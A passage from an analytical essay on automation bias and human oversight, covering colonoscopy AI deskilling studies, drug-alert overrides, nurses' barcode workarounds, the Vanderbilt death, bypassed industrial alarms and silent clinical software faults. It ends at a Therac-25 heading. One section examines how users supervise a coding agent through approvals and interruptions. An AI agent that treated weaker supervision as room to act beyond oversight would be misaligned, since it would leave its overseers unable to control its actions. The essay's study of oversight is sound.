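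In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial at these centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

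This is a before-and-after comparison. No group of doctors worked through the same months without ever having the AI, so anything else that changed in those months could explain some or all of the drop. Several things did change:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it, counting those with and without AI.
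- The mix of patients shifted, and for 37% of them the researchers did not know why they had come for the examination.
- The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the busier doctors had hurried.

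With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in trials than it is, because the doctors it is compared with have already become worse. But if fewer of the new patients had adenomas, detection rates after the AI's introduction would be lower both with and without it, even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

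Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They averaged about 39 examinations each with AI (734 in total) and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change over a few months for other reasons, but that experience also makes it harder to believe that they lost their skill to the AI so fast. Their own explanation is that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible without the AI. That would be closer to reduced checking than to lost skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

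Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the original paper, proposed that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors, in a reply printed alongside the letter, called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials.

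### Following the same doctors for longer

A Norwegian trial has since followed individual doctors before, during and after their use of AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors between 2021 and 2025, counting those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

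| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss once the AI was gone. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

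The two studies may both be right. Researchers measured the Polish doctors without AI while they were still using it on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is removed. They also mention an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen with AI on. Doctors might carry this habit into the next day's examinations without AI.

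But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors may also have gained skill through ordinary practice during the years of the trial, which would hide a loss caused by the AI. The trial left out polyps under 5 mm, which could hide lapses in spotting them.

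The evidence is thinner on Bainbridge's worry about successors who never learn the work without automation. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to others who had trained conventionally, and found that the AI-trained group later performed higher-quality colonoscopies. This contradicts the simple prediction that learning with AI produces weaker doctors. However, the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or supervision could easily account for the result.

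### Approving a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how software developers use Claude Code, the company's AI agent that writes and runs computer code. Users approve each action by default but can switch on automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

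Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a different way of supervising, in which experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. If so, they have kept real authority and use it more selectively. A user who approves no individual edits but stops the agent once at the right moment may exercise more judgement than one who approves 100 harmless file edits in a row.

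This reading is open to doubt because the curves compare accounts at different stages, and Anthropic does not say that they follow a fixed group of people. Suppose a fifth of newcomers always use automatic approval, the rest never do, and those who use it are 2.7 times as likely as the rest to reach 750 sessions. The rate of automatic approval would rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions anyway, and that the default setting pushes newcomers towards approving each step.

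The figures also don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but users still let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted, and The Decoder, a news site, summarized the same data as experienced users not intervening much more often. Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, average interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The decline could reflect justified trust, growing complacency or some of each.

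Anthropic estimated that, in other companies' products built on its models, a human was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. People may therefore supervise least where errors are hardest to find. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, but a physician often can't test a diagnosis that way. Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop differently where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

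A programmer working on her own project is free to turn on automatic approval. But if her employer requires a person to approve every change to a payment system, routinely using that setting there gradually weakens the requirement, because she didn't have the authority to hand the decision to the software.

### Two kinds of experience

Experience with the task and experience with the software may have opposite effects on how well a professional catches the software's errors. A radiologist who has read mammograms for 20 years has more knowledge to weigh against a wrong suggestion, which fits the smaller drop in accuracy among very experienced readers in the Dratsch experiment. A year of using software that is nearly always right gives her little practice at catching its errors and good reason to expect none. If task expertise reduces the tendency to accept wrong suggestions without removing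 it, the radiology results are easier to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are also vulnerable.

Users can also be too reluctant to follow good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians using the model didn't match its score. Poor prompting is one possible reason. Another is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, in which case their veto was real but did not help patients. Counting vetoes therefore can't establish whether supervision works, because a veto is useful only when it stops a software error.

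### Training and interfaces

Telling people about automation bias probably isn't enough to prevent it. In a trial described by Sánchez, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy received advice from a language model on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the other half. The course didn't remove the effect, though it may have reduced it. The trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

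Training that exposes people to software failures has better support. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss a laboratory study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which participants supervised a simulated process with an automated aid. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail, though they still did not check everything. This fits the idea of learned carelessness, since experiencing a failure gives people more reason to check than a warning does.

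Changing what the interface shows reviewers, and when, can help. According to Janhonen and colleagues, the 2023 crossover study tried a strategy of suppressing AI output and reported fewer clinician errors. In a study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, a wrong automated diagnosis made readers less accurate, and the researchers recommended showing several possible diagnoses instead of one. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are plausible, but his mammography experiment did not test them. Sánchez warns that explanations generated after a prediction can raise users' trust without making them better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

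Software can also ask for a decision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask its user for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. A question directs the user's attention to a particular point, which is easier to sustain than watching everything. But questions don't help with errors the software makes with high confidence, and a user who gets used to them may take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, as the breast-screening readers apparently did.

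To preserve skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend practicing regularly with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation, and measuring performance with and without it separately. The Norwegian results give some hope that doctors can keep or regain their unaided performance. However, the inexperienced doctors in that trial found polyps of at least 5 mm in about 40 of every 100 patients with AI, compared with 32 before they had it. A hospital that schedules days without AI for such doctors should therefore expect them to miss some polyps that the software would have pointed out, which is a good reason to do as much of the practice as possible in simulation.

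## What happens when professionals work around the software's controls?

Professionals can also take decisions back from software. A physician may override a drug warning, a nurse may use a workaround (a way of getting the work done that avoids a control), and an oil rig crew may bypass an alarm by disabling or suspending it. They often have a good reason, so the number of such acts is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

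### How a drug warning works

When a physician at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital prescribes a drug, software checks it against the patient's recorded allergies. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), the software raises an alert if the patient has a recorded allergy to that drug, to another in the same class, or to one in a related allergen group. The alert interrupts the order, and the physician either accepts it or overrides it and picks a reason from a list.

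The software raised 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of the alerts were poor. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the allergy list, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, usually after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues think the hospital may be able to safely suppress more than half of the alerts.

But prescribers treated the better warnings almost the same way, overriding 98.7% of the alerts for an exact match and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians at the hospital said informally that they often know when an alert is coming and select a meaningless override reason, such as the default. A physician who does this may be right nearly every time, but she will dismiss the rare important warning just as quickly.

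Other hospitals reserve interruptions for the more serious problems. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes three levels of drug interaction alert at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. For a life-threatening interaction, the software imposed a hard stop, and the physician had to discontinue one of the drugs to proceed. For an interaction likely to cause serious injury, it imposed a soft stop, which she could override by giving a reason. It displayed less serious interactions without interrupting her. The organisation had also cut back its rules over the years to reduce false alarms. Physicians still overrode 60% of the 24,849 soft stops between 2009 and 2011, a far lower rate than in Birmingham.

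### How many overrides are justified?

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, researchers also judged whether the overrides were appropriate by comparing the physician's reason with guidelines and the patient's record.

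| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The share of overrides judged appropriate varies too widely to show whether overrides are mostly safe or mostly careless. The ranges given here may even understate the variation, because the review also lists a study in which only 12% of kidney-related overrides were judged appropriate. Reviewers within each study usually agreed with one another, so careless judging probably doesn't explain the differences. Hospitals have different rules and patients, and each research team set its own criteria. In one study of intensive care, reviewers judged none of the overrides of interaction alerts appropriate,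 while in another they judged 82% appropriate.

Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm to patients. The review lists all five as finding more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. That is a reason to worry about inappropriate overrides, but it doesn't show that a high override rate is harmful in itself.

An override that looks appropriate when the physician makes it can also become inappropriate later. Slight and colleagues judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, all from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. They then checked the patients' records to see whether the prescribers had done what their reasons implied. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the test was ordered in time in only 43 of them. Across all reasons, 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) had both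 a good reason and the follow-up to match it. These rates may not apply to ordinary prescribers, because the sample came from the heaviest overriders. But a hospital that reads only the reasons in its override log will overestimate how well its patients are protected.

The person who overrides an alert may not be the one who made the prescribing decision. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) reports observations of prescribers on three heart wards in a London hospital. Senior doctors made most of the decisions on ward rounds, while junior doctors typed in the orders and saw the alerts. Prescribers overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds and 51% at other times. One alert required an assessment of the patient's risk of blood clots, which the junior doctors normally did in the afternoon,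 and during rounds they overrode it 14 times out of 15. The study was small, covered only two kinds of alert and did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, but it suggests that moving an alert to another time of day can change how people respond to it.

### Does alert fatigue grow over time?

Many researchers blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings because they receive so many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, pointed out that this could have two different causes. Clinicians might receive more alerts than they can sort through (cognitive overload), or they might get used to an alert and stop noticing it (desensitisation). A hospital should respond to overload by cutting useless alerts, whereas changing how an alert looks might help with desensitisation.

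The researchers tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, as well as drug alerts. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

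If the first relationship is causal, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With five reminders, she would accept about 10%, or 0.5 per visit. Each new reminder may be justified on its own and still leave patients slightly worse off.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. They could not run the same test on drug alerts, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, so acceptance had almost no room to decline.

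In 2016, a hospital in Seoul introduced a record system that shows drug warnings in a line under the prescription instead of in a pop-up, so that doctors can carry on without interruption. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) analysed 2.7 million alerts from the system's first 18 months. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, which the researchers considered low compared with earlier studies. But the override rate began to rise after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

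The rise in overrides could reflect desensitisation, but the number of alerts also rose after a year, so overload would explain it equally well. It is also unclear how much the new design helped, because Cha and colleagues give no override rate for the old system and counted an override whenever a doctor left the order unchanged, even if she had read the warning and rightly disagreed. Still, the rise suggests that a hospital shouldn't judge a redesigned alert by its first few months.

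### Barcode checks at the bedside

An override leaves a record, but a workaround may leave no record or a false one. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel and colleagues studied how nurses in five US hospitals got around the barcode check on drugs and wristbands. They documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to the summary in *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*.

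Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on computer carts, which let them scan a copy and get the software's approval without going near the patient. Others scanned drugs for several patients in advance and carried them all on one cart, where they could mix up the drugs after the check. Both workarounds left a record of a completed scan, so a manager who tracked the share of doses scanned would see these nurses as fully compliant.

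Many of the causes were mundane. Barcodes were torn, smudged or missing, and patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands. Scanner batteries ran out, the wireless connection dropped, and some drugs came without a barcode. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of qualitative studies, found much the same problems, along with interruptions and extra steps that slowed nurses down. When a patient is in pain and the scanner can't read the label, the nurse has to either break the rule or make the patient wait.

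A copied barcode may stay on the cart long after someone has replaced the scanner. Using it then saves the nurse a walk but deprives the patient of the safety check. A colleague who borrows the cart may not know the label is a copy.

### The death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was improving after a brain bleed and was due for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed. RaDonda Vaught, who was helping out across the unit and training a new colleague, used an override to take out the paralysing drug vecuronium instead.

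Prosecutors built their case on the warnings Vaught had missed. According to KFF Health News' *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry*, court documents listed at least five warnings or pop-ups about a paralysing drug. The cap of the vial carried another warning. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that the nurse has to mix. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* says she turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions and never read the name on the front. The imaging area had no barcode scanner. Vaught injected the drug and left. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day, after her family agreed to withdraw care.

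Vanderbilt's policy required a pharmacist to review an order for a high-alert drug before anyone took the drug from a cabinet, unless a delay would harm the patient. Federal inspectors quoted the policy in *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a report from CMS, the agency that runs the federal Medicare and Medicaid insurance programmes. The policy listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug. But according to PSQH, the hospital had no specific precautions against removing vecuronium by override, so any nurse could use the exception at the cabinet at any time.

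Vaught told the state nursing board that overrides were part of daily practice and that nurses couldn't get even a bag of fluids without one. She said that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days, and that the hospital had told nurses to use them because a new electronic record system was delaying the cabinets. Others supported parts of this account:

- A former Vanderbilt nurse, whom the prosecution had called, testified that all the hospital's nurses were having delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get past them, as KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports.
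- A nurse educator from Vaught's own unit testified that overrides were common that December, according to The Independent's *Defense rests in trial of ex-nurse who made medication error*.

The hospital's medication safety officer, however, testified that the technical problem had ended weeks before Murphey's death. This comes from UF Health's *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a newsletter by another hospital system that openly sided with Vaught. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that its nurses widely used overrides to get past delays.

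Whether the boundary had eroded depends partly on when the cabinets were repaired. If someone with the authority to do so told nurses to use overrides while the cabinets were slow, that was an authorised transfer of control, even if it was risky. If nurses kept using overrides after the repair, they did so without approval. Cabinet delays don't directly explain Vaught's override, however. According to UF Health, the sedative was on Murphey's list in the cabinet, and Vaught missed it because she searched for the brand name. But after weeks of faults, a nurse who can't find a drug may well assume that the cabinet has failed again.

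The nurse educator also testified that nurses had come to rely on the barcode scanner, and that most don't look closely at a drug unless the scanner warns them. On this occasion there was no scanner. If the educator is right, authority had moved in both directions on the same ward, with nurses overruling the cabinet every day while trusting the scanner to catch their mistakes.

Vanderbilt fired Vaught, settled with the family and did not report the error to regulators as the law required. The local medical examiner recorded a natural death. Federal inspectors came in October 2018 after an anonymous tip and found that the hospital had put all its patients in immediate jeopardy. At Vaught's trial a state investigator testified that the health department thought Vanderbilt bore "a heavy burden of responsibility", but the state did not penalise the hospital. The nursing board revoked Vaught's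 licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and she did not go to prison.

Prosecuting Vaught did not itself change the cabinets. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found at least seven other incidents since her arrest in 2019 in which staff searched a cabinet with three or fewer letters and gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. In one similar mix-up, a nurse took out verapamil, a heart drug, instead of Versed. In response to the Vaught case, cabinet makers let hospitals require up to five letters, enough to distinguish all three drug names, but not every hospital has turned this on. The health system Hackensack Meridian raised its minimum from one letter to five, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

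### A warning that physicians could not easily dismiss

If physicians ignore soft stops, a hospital might make them harder to override. Strom and colleagues tested this approach at two Philadelphia hospitals in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university health system where he worked, that few drug interactions have such clear clinical importance.

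The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the usual arrangement or to a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician confirmed that the patient needed both drugs. Confirming was deliberately inconvenient and required a call to the pharmacy, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. HCPLive describes the usual arrangement as a pop-up that clinicians could easily override, but Penn Medicine describes it as an intervention by a pharmacist.

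The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group (111 of 194) and 13.5% in the other group (20 of 148). But four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group got one of the drugs late. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports waits of up to three days. None of the patients was harmed, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that giving other patients the usual arrangement would be unethical.

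At the usual arrangement's success rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block changed roughly 85 more. The trial measured orders, not bleeding, so nobody knows how many of those 85 patients would have bled. If one in 100 would have, the block would have prevented about one bleed while delaying treatment for four people who needed it. The ten-minute measure also counts a cancelled order as a success even if the patient needed the drug. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals received both drugs, Strom said, and some, such as certain HIV patients, needed both.

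A hard stop blocks right orders as well as wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of blocked orders that were right, *D* the harm from delaying a right order and *H* the harm from letting a wrong one through. The stop reduces harm only if

(1 − a)·H > a·D

If 68% of the orders were right, as with the overrides in the Boston sample, a hard stop would be justified only if a wrong order did more than twice as much harm as a delay. If 95% were right, a wrong order would have to do more than 19 times as much harm. A hospital can therefore justify a hard stop for a combination that is nearly always wrong and very dangerous, but not for one that is usually right. It also needs to know how long the workaround takes at three in the morning, because the harm from a delay depends on that.

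Merely requiring clinicians to answer an alert may change nothing. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert about warfarin and common anti-inflammatory painkillers that clinicians had to answer before continuing, in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. It did no better than the commercial system's passive alert. Forced answers can also cause errors. The London blood-clot alert blocked each drug until the prescriber completed an assessment or gave a reason for overriding it. One doctor told Bell and colleagues about sometimes forgetting the override button after entering many drugs. Once, a colleague came to ask why a patient's potassium had not been prescribed.

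### Bypassed alarms and interlocks in industry

In a chemical plant or on a drilling rig, a safety function can act automatically, so people who want to stop it have to disable it. On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. The rig's gas detectors could set off a general alarm automatically, but the crew had "inhibited" that function. The detectors still reported to the bridge, where someone had to decide whether to sound the alarm. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that managers didn't want false alarms waking people at night.

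Williams also testified that he found a gas safety system for the drillers' cabin bypassed. When he switched it back on, he said, a supervisor bypassed it again and told him the company's whole fleet ran that way. The US Coast Guard's investigation report (2011) listed the bypassing of gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the rig's serious safety failings. It also criticised poorly maintained electrical equipment and a lack of training on when to shut down the engines.

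Transocean, which owned the rig, defended the alarm setting as deliberate. It argued that a person should control the general alarm so that a minor local problem didn't rouse everyone, and that repeated false alarms make a rig less safe. The research on alert fatigue partly supports this argument. But the setting relies heavily on the person on the bridge to recognise a real emergency and act within minutes. On the night of the explosion, many gas detectors went off at once, and the bridge crew did not sound the general alarm until after the first explosion. The inhibited alarm may have deprived people of a few minutes of warning, but it did not cause the blowout, which the presidential commission on the disaster traced to other mistakes, including a misread pressure test.

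At a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia, an interlock was meant to keep pesticide waste out of a treatment vessel until the solvent inside was hot enough to break the waste down safely. An interlock is a device or program that makes a dangerous action impossible until set conditions are met. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2011 report, the vessel's heater was too weak to reach the required temperature, so operators had long bypassed the interlock at start-up. In August 2008 they did so again, the pesticide built up, and the vessel exploded, killing two workers.

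### Poor discipline or a poor control?

Managers and prosecutors tend to see a workaround as a breach of discipline, and some of the evidence supports them. The Boston software did not stop physicians from ordering the tests they had promised. In New York, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts from the same system, though even the nurse practitioners accepted fewer than 1%. People differ in how seriously they take a control.

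Many safety researchers read a workaround as evidence that the control doesn't fit the work. This explains why whole groups work around the same control better than carelessness or poor discipline does. It is hard to believe that nearly all the prescribers in Birmingham are careless, and stricter discipline would not have made the Bayer heater hotter. Nurses may even feel that good care requires a workaround. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) refers in its title to the tension of using workarounds to be a "good nurse".

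One way to choose between these readings is to ask whether a careful person could have obeyed the control and still done the job in time. A careful operator at Bayer couldn't have, at least not with that heater, but a careful nurse at Vanderbilt probably could have, since the right drug was in the cabinet and the scan was not an emergency. If Vaught's account is accurate, though, nurses there could get a bag of fluids only by override, so even a careful nurse couldn't have obeyed the control in that case. Both readings may therefore apply to Vanderbilt, where Vaught may have been careless with the vial and the hospital may have made overriding normal.

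When a control fits the work badly, the person at the bedside still isn't entitled to change the rule for everyone. A nurse who tapes a copied barcode to her cart solves her own problem but removes a protection that colleagues and patients still count on. She can report the broken scanner, and her managers can then repair it or openly permit another way of checking. If they know about the copied barcode and do neither, disciplining her after an accident punishes the person least able to fix the scanner.

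## How do software updates and new connections change who decides?

A nurse who tapes a copied barcode to her cart knows that she has changed something, but a programmer who edits a default or an analyst who gives a drug a new code number may not. Either edit can change whether the software or the clinician decides, for every clinician in the hospital at once, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Defaults and thresholds

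Suppose the order form for heparin suggests a starting dose and 80% of physicians leave it unchanged. A physician signs every order, but whoever chose the suggested dose has in effect set it for four patients in five. The hospital's pharmacy committee is entitled to change that number. If a vendor's update changes it and nobody at the hospital compares the old form with the new one, the vendor has set the dose without having that right.

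A threshold is harder to notice than a default, because it determines which cases never come to a person's attention. Imagine a program that scores 1,000 patients for sepsis, 50 of whom have it:

| Alert when the score exceeds | Patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis | Unflagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 35 | 15 |

Raising the alert threshold spares physicians 110 false alarms, but the software also stops flagging ten patients who have sepsis. This changes little if physicians examine every patient anyway. If they mostly examine flagged patients, whoever raised the threshold has decided for them not to examine another 120. A vendor's engineer can make this clinical decision by editing one number. It may be the right decision, since physicians who get fewer false alarms may respond better to the remaining alerts.

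### Reminders that stopped appearing

In February 2013, a researcher demonstrating the electronic record at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston tried to show a reminder about amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The software should have suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had no test in the past year, but it suggested nothing for several test patients who qualified. In November 2009, someone had changed the record's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, and nobody had updated the reminder's rule, which still looked for 40.

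Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated this failure and three others at the same hospital.

| Reminder | What changed | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Someone changed the drug's code | More than three years | 9,774 reminders missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 reminders missing |
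| All reminders | An upgrade tidied up some of the program's code | A few days | 859,182 reminders too many |
| Clot-preventing drugs for heart patients | A separate drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 reminders too many |

The researchers estimated these numbers by projecting the normal trend across each faulty period. The numbers are counts of reminders, not patients, and the same reminder can appear several times for one patient. Physicians would also have ignored some of the missing reminders.

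Users noticed unneeded reminders quickly. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears, and many people complained at once. When a reminder was missing, users had no visible error to report. The thyroid reminder also disappeared gradually, because the records of patients already on amiodarone kept the old code and new patients didn't qualify for a test in their first year.

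Even after the researchers spotted the gap in the lead reminders, they struggled to explain it. Staff had to log every rule change by hand, but the log listed none for this rule since 2006. A fault in the separate automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of edits. Wright and colleagues finally had the hospital restore old backup tapes, which showed that someone had added conditions about gender and smoking without specifying which values should match. As a result, the rule could never apply. Someone later removed the conditions, again without logging the change. The researchers suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule.

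Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, so physicians had the same duty throughout. But physicians who had come to rely on the software's reminder now had to remember the test without it, and nobody had told them. This shift from software back to people might have been harmless if the physicians had known about it.

To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, who are responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had experienced a malfunction. Eighteen had seen malfunctions after record system upgrades, and 18 after changes to codes or data fields. Officers with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer, but they most often learned of malfunctions from users, who tend to miss the silent ones.

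The problem extends beyond the Boston hospital, which had built its own record system. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. A 2025 paper, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, still lists software releases and changes in hospital policy among the causes.

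### One program's output as another's input

The rule behind the reminder for clot-preventing drugs was correct, but it relied on a separate service to identify which drugs belonged to that class. After a restart, the service classified no drugs as belonging to it, so the software advised physicians to prescribe such a drug to heart patients who were already taking one. Physicians could reject each suggestion, but they could not find the fault, which was in a system they never saw. The technical teams took weeks to find it.

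Shared lists cause similar trouble. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine malfunctions involving how a patient receives a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the rest of the body, so a warning written for tablets could appear when a physician orders a cream.

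A new connection can change who decides even if every program works properly. Suppose physicians treat a sepsis score as one clue among several. The IT department then feeds the score into a program that assigns intensive care beds, and a low score now sends a patient to an ordinary ward before a physician has considered the case. The sepsis program is unchanged and as accurate as before. But its output has become binding in the sense Liu and colleagues proposed for scheduling software, unless a later step can restore the option of an intensive care bed.

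Warnings about the quality of information can also get lost as it is passed on. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, yet the executive may never see the doubts and assumptions in the original, a loss Hill calls qualification attrition. Hill's theory is about executives and he has not tested it, but a sepsis score could easily lose its caveats the same way. A physician who opens the record can see that the score rests on a blood test from twelve hours ago, while the bed program may receive only the number.

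*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, warns of longer chains, in which a diagnostic program sends its output to a scheduling program that triggers a request to an insurer. Each program treats its input as authoritative, so an early error may have spread into several systems by the time a person looks at the result.

### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

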